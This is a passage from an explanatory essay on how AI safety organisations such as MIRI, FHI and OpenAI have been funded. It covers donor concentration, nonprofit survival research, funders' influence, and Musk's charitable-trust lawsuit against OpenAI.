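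FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022 and the Future Fund closed. Recipients had to return many of the donations made after 11 August as part of the bankruptcy process. McAleese's $32 million estimate excludes these later donations. It is based on the Future Fund's list of grants, so it measures what the fund promised, which may be more than it paid.

The date of a payment therefore mattered a lot. A researcher who received a year's money in March could have spent most of it before the collapse, while someone paid in September might have hired staff with money that they now had to give back. When Delo's partnership with Open Philanthropy ended, other donors had been able to cover his part of MIRI's grant, but the Future Fund's grantees had to find new funders themselves.

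SFF probably filled part of the gap. By McAleese's count, it had given $53 million to AI safety since 2019, and more than half of that came in 2023, the year after the collapse. AI Impacts was among the recipients, with $341,000. Tallinn, SFF's main donor, was also the main backer of Lightspeed Grants, a new programme that planned to give away $5 million in its first round. These sums do not show how many of the Future Fund's grantees found other support, and some of the increase might have happened anyway.

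### The main funders in 2026

The table shows Manifund's estimates in millions of dollars. A dash marks missing information.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Main source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Moskovitz and Tuna |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | a stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | wealthy donors it advises |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | – |
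| Astralis Foundation | – | 100 | more than a dozen donors |
| SFF | 35 | 64 | Tallinn and Moskovitz |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | several donors |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |
| Four smaller funders | 7 | 33 | various |

If these forecasts are right, the total will be about $1.85 billion and Coefficient's share will fall to 54 per cent. But Coefficient's $1 billion covers all catastrophic risks, including pandemics. By 1 November its two main public grant lists included only $287 million for 2026, but they left out some very large awards, including one of $160 million. The OpenAI Foundation had not yet published a list of its grants for what it calls AI resilience.

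The funders in the table are also less independent of each other than they appear. SFF used to distribute mainly Tallinn's money, but Moskovitz provided $29 million of the $63 million in its main 2026 round. He is also backing Lightcone Commons, which began in July 2026 and is separate from FLI's Lightcone Foundation. A charity with grants from Coefficient, SFF and Lightcone Commons may therefore be receiving Moskovitz's money through all three. BlueDot Impact, one of the smaller funders, has itself received $25.6 million from Coefficient.

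The Long-Term Future Fund, which gave MIRI $100,000 in 2020, closed in August 2026. A smaller successor, the Transformative AI Fund, took its place.

Growing public interest in AI has brought in few new large donors. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* observed that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had long been involved. Jed McCaleb's Navigation Fund once announced that it was giving $20 million a year to AI safety, but Manifund found no sign that it had done so.

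Coefficient Giving is encouraging charities to ask for more money. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, one of its leaders took particular pride in cases where staff had persuaded grantees to propose bigger plans. Redwood Research, a technical research laboratory, received more than $70 million over two years.

Coefficient has struggled to hire enough people to assess such grants. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from its AI team, said that a new grantmaker would probably distribute more than $30 million in the first year. The team had an obvious reason to make the job sound important, but $30 million over a working year of 2,000 hours is $15,000 an hour. In 2016, Dewey alone spent an hour assessing MIRI's research for every $5,000 that Open Philanthropy gave.

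## How dependence on few sources affects survival

In its first two years OpenAI got about 60 per cent of its donations from Elon Musk, and by 2020 Open Philanthropy was paying for more than half of MIRI's work. Both organisations survived, although a charity that relies this heavily on one donor could collapse if the donor loses interest. FHI, the only one of the three to close, still had unspent money. Studies of American charities suggest that having several kinds of income modestly improves an organisation's chances of survival.

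### Measuring concentration

Income concentration is the degree to which an organisation's income comes from few sources. Its score is the sum of the squares of each source's share of total income. A charity with a single donor scores 1, one with ten equal donors scores 10 × 0.1² = 0.10, and one with thousands of small donors scores close to 0. Dividing 1 by the score gives the number of equal donors that would produce it.

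On the published split for 2005 to 2016 (60 per cent from the Oxford Martin School and 20 per cent each from Amlin and private donors), FHI's score is

0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.44,

the same as for a charity with 2.3 equal donors.

This calculation treats all the private donors as one source. If there were four, each giving 5 per cent of the total, their squared shares would add up to 0.01 instead of 0.04, and FHI's score would fall to 0.41. The score could not fall below 0.40 even with thousands of private donors, because the Martin School and Amlin alone account for that much. Adding the £1.2 million in grants from the Future of Life Institute, which the published split leaves out, would lower the score to about 0.3.

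The records for MIRI and OpenAI identify only some of the large donors, so their scores are ranges. The lower figure is the score if all the other money came from many tiny gifts. The higher figure is the score if that money came from as few sources as possible, with none giving more than the largest known donor.

| Organisation | Period | Largest source | Share | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
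| FHI | 2005–2016 | Oxford Martin School | 60% | 0.40–0.44 |
| MIRI | 2010 | Peter Thiel | 27% | 0.07–0.26 |
| MIRI | 2020 | Open Philanthropy | about 56% | 0.32–0.51 |
| MIRI | 2021 | an anonymous cryptocurrency investor | 61% | 0.40–0.45 |
| OpenAI (charity) | 2016–2017 | Elon Musk | about 60% | 0.35–0.52 |
| OpenAI (charity) | 2016–2021 | Elon Musk | about 29% | 0.13–0.26 |

The shares for Thiel in 2010 and Open Philanthropy in 2020 rest on the same assumptions as in the earlier tables.

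Combining several years of funding into one score can hide dependence. If a charity has a different sole donor in each of three years, and each gives the same amount, it scores 0.33 for the whole period, although it never had more than one donor at a time. FHI's score probably hides some dependence in this way, because Amlin only began paying in 2013.

A high score can also result from a gift that makes a charity safer. A charity that receives $100,000 from each of ten donors scores 0.10. If an eleventh donor gives $1 million, the score rises to about 0.28, but the charity is safer than before as long as it saves some of the extra money. MIRI's high score for 2021 reflects a windfall of this kind.

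### Research on other charities

Carroll and Stater (2009), in *Revenue Diversification in Nonprofit Organizations*, used records of almost 300,000 American charities from 1991 to 2003 to examine whether varied income is steadier. They measured how far each charity's income strayed from its expected level. Charities that drew more evenly on donations, earned income and investments had smaller swings, while those that relied mainly on donations had larger ones. But a charity's size mattered more than its mix of income, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Put at Least One Egg in Another Basket*.

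Chikoto, Ling and Neely (2016), in *The Adoption and Use of the Hirschman–Herfindahl Index in Nonprofit Research*, used a similar measure of volatility on 103,701 charities and found no overall link between volatility and diversification. They also showed that the result can depend on how researchers group income sources. In their example, one charity receives $1, $49 and $50 from three sources, and another receives $25, $25 and $50. If a researcher combines the first two sources, both charities get a concentration score of 0.50. Counting all three separately gives scores of 0.49 and 0.375, so the second charity's income is clearly less concentrated.

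Concentrated income may help a charity grow. *Building Nonprofit Financial Capacity* (Chikoto and Neely, 2014) found that charities with more concentrated income in 1998 tended to grow faster over the next five years. A later paper estimated the difference for charities that depended on several kinds of donation. Five-year growth was about 16 percentage points lower for a charity with income spread evenly over thirteen categories than for a similar one with all its income in one category. With only three broad categories, the difference was about 7 points.

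In *How Nonprofits Get Really Big*, Foster and Fine (2007) identified 144 American nonprofits, excluding hospitals and colleges, that were founded since 1970 and had reached $50 million in annual revenue by 2003. Of the 110 with good financial data, about 90 per cent had one dominant type of funder, which supplied just over 90 per cent of their money on average.

Most of the leaders Foster and Fine interviewed still avoided relying on a single funder. Population Services International, a health charity, once got more than 90 per cent of its roughly $4 million in revenue from the US government's aid agency. By the time its revenue passed $200 million, it still relied mainly on governments, but these now included Germany, Britain and the Netherlands. But Foster and Fine studied only charities that had succeeded, and an unknown number of others may have concentrated on one type of funder and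 failed.

The best evidence on survival itself is *How Do Nonprofits Fail?* (Lu, Shon and Zhang, 2019), which followed 272,729 American charities between 2005 and 2015. A charity counted as dissolved if it failed to file a tax return for three years in a row, lost its tax-exempt status and never regained it. By this test, 9,663 charities dissolved, or 3.5 per cent.

Lu and colleagues divided income into donations, fees for services, investment income and everything else. In any given year, a charity with its income spread evenly over all four was about 40 per cent less likely to dissolve than a similar charity with only one. Few charities could change their income that much, but according to the model, one that went from relying entirely on donations to getting 20 per cent of its income from fees would reduce its risk by about 20 per cent.

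The absolute risk was also small. About 0.7 per cent of charities dissolved in an average year, so a 40 per cent reduction would save about three in every thousand a year. Age had a comparable link to survival, with the risk about 2 per cent lower for each extra year. The researchers warned that their results were correlations. Good managers might attract varied income and also keep a charity open for other reasons.

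These studies are hard to apply to AI safety because they mostly compare types of income rather than individual donors. A charity with a thousand equal donors and no other income scores 0.001 for concentration if researchers count each donor, but 1 if they count donations as a single source. Donations made up 95 per cent of MIRI's income in 2015, so these studies would have rated it as highly concentrated however many people gave. They therefore don't show how much safer MIRI would have been with a hundred donors than with ten.

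### Why the findings conflict

ChiaKo Hung and Mark Hager combined decades of this research in a 2019 meta-analysis. In Nonprofit Quarterly's *Is Diversification of Revenue Good for Nonprofit Financial Health*, they called the results "messy and conflicting", partly because researchers had studied different outcomes. Steady income, fast growth and survival are all signs of financial health, but the same funding mix may not produce all three. For example, a charity can survive for decades without growing, or collapse after growing quickly on one large grant.

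Every new source also takes work to win and manage. FHI's 308 emails over one small grant were an extreme example. An organisation that is good at persuading individual donors may be bad at writing grant applications, and must hire someone or take staff away from other work. For a charity with three employees, a fifth funder may not be worth the extra work.

New income can also reduce existing income. Hung and Hager describe a museum visitor who buys a book in the gift shop and then feels no need to donate. The museum makes $15 on the book but loses a $150 donation. Something similar can happen between large funders. *The crowding‐out effect within government funding*, a study of American international development charities from 1995 to 2014, found that charities with more money from their main funder received significantly less from others. The effect was weaker for larger organisations.

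Most of the benefit of adding sources may come from the first few steps. William Foster, who co-wrote the study of large nonprofits, told Stanford Social Innovation Review that Carroll and Stater's results showed the first 5 or 10 per cent of diversification to matter most. The index also falls more with the first steps than with later ones. If a charity with a single donor finds another who provides 10 per cent of its income, its score falls from 1 to 0.82. Raising the new donor's share to 20 per cent lowers the score by less, to 0.68.

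Several sources can also fail at the same time. *How Does Nonprofit Revenue Diversification Affect Revenue Volatility* (Choi, 2025) followed about ten thousand American charities through the financial crisis of 2008. Varied income made their revenue steadier from 2004 to 2006, but this benefit disappeared during the recession and had not returned by 2012. Varied income may not protect a charity in a recession because donations, investment returns and customers' spending can all fall together.

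### When ten donors carry the risk of three

Suppose a charity receives $100,000 a year from each of ten donors, and each donor has a 20 per cent chance of stopping in any year. On average the charity loses $200,000. If the donors decide independently, the charity is very unlikely to lose most of its income at once.

Now suppose the donors fall into one group of four and two groups of three. The members of each group made their money in the same industry, so either all of them stop or all of them continue. Each donor still has a 20 per cent chance of stopping.

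| Result for the year | Ten independent donors | Ten donors in three groups | One donor giving $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Chance of losing nothing | 11% | 51% | 80% |
| Chance of losing at least half | 3% | 10% | 20% |
| Chance of losing everything | about 1 in 10 million | 1 in 125 | 1 in 5 |

The charity with grouped donors has good years far more often than the one with independent donors, so a few calm years reveal little about how exposed it is. Its concentration score is 0.10 if it counts each donor separately, but 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.34 if it counts each group as a single source, which is equivalent to about three equal donors.

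A general formula covers donors who are only partly linked. If *n* donors give equal amounts that vary equally, and the average correlation between any two of them is *r*, their combined gifts are as steady as those of

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent donors. In the example *r* is about 0.27, and the formula gives 2.9. A thousand donors with the same average correlation would be as steady as fewer than four independent ones. Once a charity has a few donors of this kind, it gains more stability from finding one whose money and opinions come from somewhere else.

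AI safety organisations have had trouble finding donors whose wealth comes from unrelated sources. At least eight of the twelve large donors that MIRI lists have clear ties to technology or cryptocurrency. Even fortunes that look separate can overlap. For example, Peter Thiel was the first outside investor in Facebook, the company that made Dustin Moskovitz rich.

Cryptocurrency poses the clearest danger. MIRI's two big gifts of 2021 came from different people, but both arrived during the same cryptocurrency boom. Counting them as one source would raise MIRI's concentration score for that year from 0.40–0.45 to 0.61–0.66. A fall in prices could make both donors less able to give again, though it would not affect the proceeds of cryptocurrency MIRI had already sold.

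Donors can also influence each other directly. Many of the field's supporters read the same forums, know each other and take advice from the same few grantmakers, so one discouraging assessment might affect several gifts. Open Philanthropy aimed to pay about half of MIRI's budget, so if other donors had left and MIRI had cut its budget, Open Philanthropy might have given less too.

But linked donors do not always act together. Thiel turned against MIRI's approach, while Jaan Tallinn, whose money also came from technology, kept giving. The FTX Future Fund collapsed in 2022, and the next year the grantmaker that distributes Tallinn's money increased its support for AI safety. Donors who know each other may abandon a charity together, but they may also hear quickly that it needs help and step in.

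### What kept MIRI alive

MIRI replaced its main supporters several times, moving from the Atkinses to Thiel and other patrons, then to Open Philanthropy and cryptocurrency investors. In several years, losing one source would have hurt it badly, although its income looks diverse over the full 25 years.

MIRI survived after the Atkinses stopped giving in 2002, probably because its costs were low. It had little to pay for besides Yudkowsky's small fellowship, so it could keep going for the three years until Thiel began donating. A charity with ten salaried researchers would have had to dismiss most of them within months.

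As MIRI grew, it needed reserves for the same protection, and the 2021 gifts provided them. It also had its own board and bank account, so it could change direction without asking a host institution.

Luck also helped MIRI, which had cultivated supporters in cryptocurrency but could not have planned on two such large gifts in one month. With the same funding mix but worse timing, it might have had to shrink sharply or merge with another group.

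### Why money explains so little about FHI

FHI's income became more concentrated after 2016. If it had received the full Open Philanthropy award of 2018 in addition to its earlier income of about £1 million a year, Open Philanthropy would have supplied roughly 82 per cent of the total, giving a concentration score of at least 0.67. The loss of this donor does not explain FHI's closure, since Open Philanthropy kept offering money. FHI closed because the university would not renew its staff's contracts.

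FHI was also financially insecure before the award, even though it had several funders. In 2017 its other supporters included the European Research Council, the Leverhulme Trust, the Future of Life Institute and several individuals, according to Open Philanthropy. But its unrestricted reserves would have lasted only four months.

FHI depended most on its host, the University of Oxford. More funders would not have removed this single point of failure, and would have created more paperwork for the faculty, which already found FHI hard to manage. The AI governance group, which had left Oxford, continued after FHI closed.

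The change of funders may still have weakened FHI by leaving it with less support inside the university. Sandberg recalls that James Martin, whose gift paid for FHI's early work, also spoke up for the institute when he visited Oxford. The school that distributed his money was part of the university and encouraged FHI's work with policymakers. Open Philanthropy gave far more money but was an outsider, and its request for FHI to have more autonomy was badly received. A funder with influence inside the university might have done better, though probably not enough to repair the poor relationship between FHI's leaders and the faculty.

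### OpenAI after its main donor left

OpenAI suffered more directly from relying on one person, since Musk's pause in 2017 soon left it with less than three months of cash.

Other donors replaced him quickly. They had given about $19 million in 2016 and 2017 combined, and the charity recorded at least $40 million from them in 2018, although $20 million of that came from a 2017 pledge.

The rising cost of computing and some founders' wish for equity explain OpenAI's change to a for-profit structure better than Musk's departure does, though the shortage of cash must have made the charity look less dependable. OpenAI still relied on a single backer after the change, because it now depended on Microsoft for both money and computing power.

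### How little three cases can prove

All three organisations had concentration scores of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 at some point, but their histories turned out very differently, and nobody could have predicted from the scores which one would close. The three cases also don't show that concentration is harmless, because the organisations differed in too many other ways. MIRI began with almost no payroll, FHI belonged to a university, and OpenAI needed computers that cost more than the other two organisations' entire budgets.

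The three organisations are also far too few to detect an effect of the size that Lu and colleagues found. Together they have existed for about 56 years. If each had a 0.7 per cent chance of closing every year, the chance of at least one closure in that time would be about 32 per cent. If varied income reduced the yearly risk by 40 per cent, the chance would still be 21 per cent, so seeing one closure barely helps to tell the two cases apart.

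Even the outcomes are hard to classify. FHI never filed an American tax return, so its closure would not have appeared in Lu and colleagues' data. OpenAI's charity still files one and would count as a survivor, although nearly all its staff moved to a company in 2019. Both organisations are well known and left plenty of records, but a two-person project that lost its only donor in 2009 might have left none.

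The collapse of FTX offers a better test, because many organisations lost funding at once for reasons unrelated to their work. A researcher could compare groups that had expected 10 per cent of their income from the Future Fund with groups that had expected 70 per cent, and count how many of each were still operating two years later. The comparison would have to account for reserves, since a heavily dependent group with a year's reserves might outlast a diversified group with almost none.

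## What donors can make an organisation do

A donor can shape an organisation's work without putting its survival at risk. The donor can choose which groups get money, attach conditions, take a seat on the board, threaten to stop giving, or sue. It is often hard to tell whether any of this changed the research, because donors mostly fund work they already like.

### Choosing whom to fund

A funder who rejects a project changes the field only if the project then doesn't happen. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition, which turned most applicants away, would be a good test of this. Its choices made little difference if the teams that narrowly lost went on to publish nearly as much about AI safety as the narrow winners, rather than returning to other subjects.

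*The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (2011), by the economists Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren, compared applicants just above and below the cut-off for grants from the US National Institutes of Health. A grant of about $1.7 million led to only about one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of 7 per cent. Many of the rejected applicants had probably found money elsewhere. An AI safety group that Open Philanthropy rejected in 2019 had far fewer other funders to approach, so a rejection probably mattered more.

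It also takes a substantial amount of money to move researchers even slightly away from their usual topics, according to Kyle Myers's *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), another study of the National Institutes of Health. Funders of AI safety may therefore have had more influence over young researchers, who had not yet chosen a subject, than over established professors.

### Attaching conditions

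A donor's condition on a gift has less effect than it seems to if the charity can move its other money. Suppose a charity has $1 million in unrestricted funds and plans to spend $400,000 on theory and $600,000 on outreach. A donor then gives it $300,000 that it can spend only on theory. The charity can spend the gift on theory work it had already planned and move $300,000 of its own money to outreach. Theory still gets $400,000, while outreach gets $900,000.

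A restricted gift of $700,000 would force the charity to spend at least $700,000 on theory. To find out whether the condition changed the charity's spending, an outsider would need to compare its total spending on theory with the budget it drew up before the offer. The accounts for the restricted gift alone would show only that the charity spent the money as required.

FHI's insurance research is a clearer case of influence, because the institute took on a subject its own staff thought was a poor fit. It had too little unrestricted money to turn such work down easily.

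Conditions can also limit what a recipient says. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, built a set of difficult mathematics problems called FrontierMath with money from OpenAI. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, and its contract stopped Epoch from revealing the funding until about the time OpenAI announced a new model's score on them in December 2024. Epoch disclosed the funding once the contract allowed it. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role, and Epoch's leaders later admitted that they should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them.

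### Open Philanthropy's seat at OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million for OpenAI, or $10 million a year for three years. Each year's payment was almost as much as Sebastian Farquhar had forecast the whole AI safety field would spend in 2017. OpenAI could use the money for any of its work, and Open Philanthropy received no shares. But Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and was to oversee safety and governance jointly with one other director.

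The grant probably explains the unpaid $20 million pledge in OpenAI's accounts at the end of 2017, since two payments of $10 million were still to come. If so, OpenAI had secured that money months before its 2018 fundraising drive, which raised only about $30 million.

OpenAI had originally asked for money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied with this larger proposal. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) explains that the funder expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership and relatively little from the money. It wanted to be close to a laboratory that was trying to build transformative AI and could attract the best researchers. It thought only OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, clearly fitted that description.

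Open Philanthropy also argued that AI safety would matter most if transformative AI arrived within 20 years. It expected that OpenAI would then have far more influence over events than organisations that worked only on reducing risks. Open Philanthropy preferred a seat on OpenAI's board to betting on one line of research, because the seat would help it understand what was happening and respond.

Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week. He expected to argue for more alignment research, careful study of future policy problems and high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy also hoped to connect OpenAI with groups such as FHI.

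Open Philanthropy disclosed close personal ties on the grant page. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had relied largely on its technical advisers when it picked out OpenAI and DeepMind, so at least two of the people it normally consulted had a stake in the choice. It also spoke to other AI laboratories and safety groups, and publishing the ties allowed readers to take them into account.

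### What the seat achieved

Open Philanthropy planned to judge the grant by whether the partnership had produced "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities" or changed Open Philanthropy's own thinking. This was a sensible test, but it is hard for an outsider to apply. OpenAI did important safety research in this period. In June 2017 its researchers, working with DeepMind, published a method for training AI systems on people's judgements of which behaviour was better, and companies later used versions of it to train chatbots. But the paper came out only three months after the grant, and Christiano and Amodei, who co-wrote it, were already at OpenAI.

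OpenAI also became more cautious about publishing its work. In February 2019 it announced a language model called GPT-2 but at first withheld the full version for fear of misuse. OpenAI had said before the grant that it expected to keep some technologies private for safety reasons, so this caution was not necessarily due to Karnofsky's influence, though Open Philanthropy had once worried that OpenAI put too much emphasis on distributing AI broadly.

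Minutes showing that Karnofsky changed a board decision would be much better evidence. A comparison with DeepMind would also help. If OpenAI and DeepMind had spent similar shares of their budgets on safety in 2016, and OpenAI's share had then risen much faster, Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board would be one plausible explanation.

The board seat did not stop OpenAI from creating a for-profit company in 2019, although Karnofsky was reportedly annoyed by the idea when the founders discussed it in 2017. It also did not keep the people closest to Open Philanthropy at OpenAI. The Amodeis left at the end of 2020 and founded a rival company, Anthropic, with several colleagues. Karnofsky, by then married to Daniela Amodei, left OpenAI's board in 2021.

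Helen Toner, a policy researcher who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board later that year. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, many for Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days. Toner then left the board. The directors had the legal power to remove Altman, but they could not run OpenAI without its staff and main investor.

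Open Philanthropy probably gained more knowledge of OpenAI than control over it. Even directors' knowledge was limited, since Toner later said the board had learned from Twitter that OpenAI had released its chatbot, ChatGPT.

### Threatening to stop

In September 2017, Elon Musk threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless its other founders committed themselves to the nonprofit. Altman and Greg Brockman quickly responded with assurances.

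Brockman was less certain in private. According to the January 2026 court order on FindLaw, he wrote in November that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit". He added that if they set up a for-profit three months later, "then it was a lie". He also thought converting OpenAI without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

The threat affected what the founders told Musk and may have delayed the for-profit company, but there is little sign that it changed the research. OpenAI kept working on the video game Dota 2, and in 2018 it produced a more ambitious system that played the full game in teams of five. Musk's influence over the founders also weakened once he stopped his regular gifts, because they found other donors and no longer needed to win back his support.

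A donor may influence an organisation's work without threatening anyone. If staff think a paper will upset their main funder, they may soften it or choose another subject, and the funder may never know. Drafts and internal emails could reveal this kind of influence, but outsiders rarely see them. Former employees are often the best witnesses, though some have grievances.

### Suing over a gift

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, and his main claim was that it had broken a charitable trust. A charitable trust exists when someone gives property for a particular charitable purpose and the recipient has a legal duty to use it that way. For example, a hospital that receives $1 million with no instructions can spend it on any of its normal work, but if the donor gives the money to support medical research, the hospital may hold it in trust for that purpose.

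Musk said he had given OpenAI his $38 million on the condition that it remain a nonprofit and make its technology open source, meaning that anyone could use and modify it. OpenAI said he had made an ordinary gift for its general work. There was no formal gift agreement. At a hearing in 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers remarked that this was a lot of money to give "on a handshake" (Fortune, 2025). Musk's lawyer answered that Musk and Altman had been very close at the time.

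In January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers ruled that the case could go to trial. She found enough evidence on both sides for a jury to decide whether Musk had attached the two terms to his donations. She also rejected OpenAI's argument that a donor's terms must add something to the charity's existing mission. A gift to a research hospital for medical research can create a trust even though the hospital already does such research, so a gift to a nonprofit could in principle depend on its remaining a nonprofit.

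OpenAI also argued that Musk had no right to sue. Traditionally, only a state's attorney general could enforce a charitable trust, partly to protect charities from harassment by members of the public. California's attorney general had declined to let Musk sue on the state's behalf, as OpenAI told the court in its *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025), so he had to sue in his own name.

Gonzalez Rogers traced how the rule had loosened. In 1964 California's Supreme Court allowed lawsuits by people with a "special interest" in a trust, such as its trustees. In 2005 a California court let a donor sue over a professorship it had paid for at the University of California, Los Angeles. The 1959 edition of a standard guide to American trust law excluded donors from those who could sue, but the 2012 edition included them.

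Musk faced a further difficulty because he had given through OpenAI's fiscal sponsor and donor-advised funds, which legally owned the money once they received it. OpenAI said he had therefore given up any interest in what happened to the money. OpenAI relied on an earlier case in which a donor, Philip Pinkert, had sued the organisation running his fund over fees he thought were too high. Pinkert lost because he had no right to advise on the money used for fees.

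Gonzalez Rogers thought Musk's position was different. He was suing the charity that had ultimately received the money, and he was relying on a right he had kept and used to recommend that the funds give to OpenAI. She also warned that a rule against such lawsuits would make many charitable trusts much harder to enforce. Her ruling does not bind other courts, but it gives donors who use these funds an argument that they can still hold the final recipient to its promises.

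### The verdict and the appeal

The trial began in late April 2026. On 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding at once, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*. As a result, Musk's claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI break the trust also failed.

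The time limit for the trust claim was three years. Musk filed the case in August 2024, so the claim would be too late if he knew, or should have known, about the alleged breach before August 2021. OpenAI could point to the draft terms for its for-profit company, which Altman had sent Musk in August 2018, and to the public announcement in March 2019. In September 2020 Musk had also written that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". He argued that the change had been gradual and that he did not learn its full extent until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023.

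A donor in this position may find that a charity's first steps away from its original purpose are too small to prove a breach. If the donor waits for stronger evidence, the time limit may run out.

Because the jurors decided the case on timing, they did not determine whether a trust existed, what its terms were, or whether OpenAI had broken them. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, the jurors also did not consider OpenAI's argument that Musk had himself behaved improperly by trying to recruit its employees for a rival business.

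Musk announced on 19 May that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and called the verdict a "calendar technicality", as The Decoder (2026) reported. His lawyer expected to ask the court's permission to appeal before his other pending claims were decided.

Musk would probably find it difficult to win an appeal. Appeals courts rarely overturn a jury's findings of fact, and Gonzalez Rogers said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for this finding, according to Fortune. The law professor Shubha Ghosh, quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, also thought appeals over time limits were very rarely possible. Even if Musk won, the appeals court might order another trial rather than decide what his gifts required.

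Philanthropy Roundtable, which defends donors' wishes, regrets in *Musk Lawsuit Raised Key Questions Impacting the Future of Philanthropy* that the case left these questions open. The group warns that even a written gift agreement can be hard to enforce, and has promoted a model state law that would give donors a clearer right to sue. Such a law would also give wealthy donors more power over charities, including those with good reasons to change their plans.

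Musk's lawsuit may have affected OpenAI's structure more than its research. In May 2025 OpenAI dropped a plan that would have ended its charity's control of the company. It had been negotiating with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have blocked the restructuring. They let a revised version proceed that October, after OpenAI agreed that the charity would keep control and that its safety committee could halt the release of a model. The lawsuit added to the pressure, but the attorneys general had more direct power. Showing that the lawsuit changed the research would require evidence of a project that OpenAI started, stopped or published because of it.

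The case also drew in much smaller organisations. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised its restructuring, including Encode and the Midas Project, for information about any links with Musk. Their leaders denied that he funded them and accused OpenAI of trying to intimidate its critics. OpenAI said it wanted to know who was behind the opposition.

### Whether a few funders narrow the field

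In December 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer of FHI and Luke Kemp of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk published *Democratising Risk*, a critique of research on human extinction and other global catastrophes. They argued that a single outlook dominated the field. In their account, researchers who held it saw technological progress as the route to an enormously valuable future, and mixed the study of how humanity might die out with a particular moral view about why that would be bad. Cremer and Kemp wanted a more diverse field that borrowed more from ordinary risk assessment and gave the public more say over its policy recommendations.

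Their paper was mostly about ideas, but the dispute over it soon became one about funding. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Cremer wrote that some people had tried to stop them from publishing, largely because they feared the paper would offend important funders. She said she and her co-author had lost friends and collaborators over it. She urged the movement to break up its large funding bodies and make its organisations less dependent on technology billionaires.

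The post received many upvotes from the forum's readers, so the community was willing to hear the criticism. The upvotes do not show that publishing it was safe, because readers who upvote a post usually have no control over grants. Outsiders also cannot easily judge the advice Cremer received, since a colleague might oppose publication because the arguments seem weak, because a funder might object, or both. Her account is better evidence that researchers feared funders than that any funder would have punished them, though fear alone can keep people from publishing.

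In a footnote to its OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy explained that it was often reluctant to supply too much of an organisation's income because the organisation might come to answer mainly to it. Open Philanthropy would then have to choose between giving advice that might be distorting and leaving the organisation with almost no accountability. It was comfortable with its share of OpenAI's funding but less comfortable with its share at other AI safety groups.

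A change in one couple's priorities can also affect a whole field of research. In 2024 Good Ventures, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation, stopped funding several smaller areas that Open Philanthropy had supported, including research on whether digital minds could have experiences that matter morally. Other funders, including Longview Philanthropy, invited proposals on that subject the following year. The work could continue because other interested funders existed, which would have been much less likely in 2016.

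Large funders have often paid for work they doubted, which is good evidence against the claim that they allow only one view. Open Philanthropy funded MIRI despite poor reviews, and funded OpenAI although it had disagreed with the laboratory's original strategy. In 2023 Open Philanthropy held a contest for essays that might change its mind about AI. One of the two first prizes went to an essay arguing that interest rates showed investors did not expect transformative AI in the next few decades.

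In these examples, funders tolerated disagreement about methods and predictions more than disagreement about basic aims. Open Philanthropy said it funded OpenAI partly because the two appeared to share values. Cremer and Kemp questioned values that many of the field's funders and researchers shared, so their criticism was a harder test of funders' tolerance. A prize is also a much smaller commitment than several years of salary. To answer the criticism fully, a large funder would have to support people who rejected its main assumptions, and keep supporting them long enough for them to develop an alternative.

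Another reply is that every funder favours some kinds of work. Academic panels had pushed FHI towards subjects that mattered less to it, and they usually reward research that fits an established discipline. A researcher who worries about AI but has no conventional credentials may have a better chance with a sympathetic patron. Academic panels and patrons are likely to reject different projects, which is a reason to keep several kinds of funder.

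Small donors have biases too. They rarely have time to study technical work, so they may give to whoever writes well or appears often in the news. In December 2025, MIRI would probably have found it much harder to attract new donors with a proof about logical uncertainty than with a bestselling book. Small donors who read the same forum as the large funders can also share their assumptions, so adding a thousand of them would not necessarily make the field more diverse.

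On balance, Cremer was right to worry about dependence on a few like-minded funders, though breaking up a large grantmaker might achieve little if the new ones hired people with the same views. A large funder with different priorities would do more. Researchers could check whether funding narrows the field by comparing the subjects of rejected and successful proposals, but most grantmakers do not publish the rejected ones.

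### Money from AI companies

Some of the newest donors owe their wealth to the companies that AI safety researchers study. The largest potential donor is OpenAI's original charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the foundation received about 26 per cent of the company, a stake then worth around $130 billion. By 2026 the stake had fallen to 22.5 per cent but was worth more because the company's value had risen.

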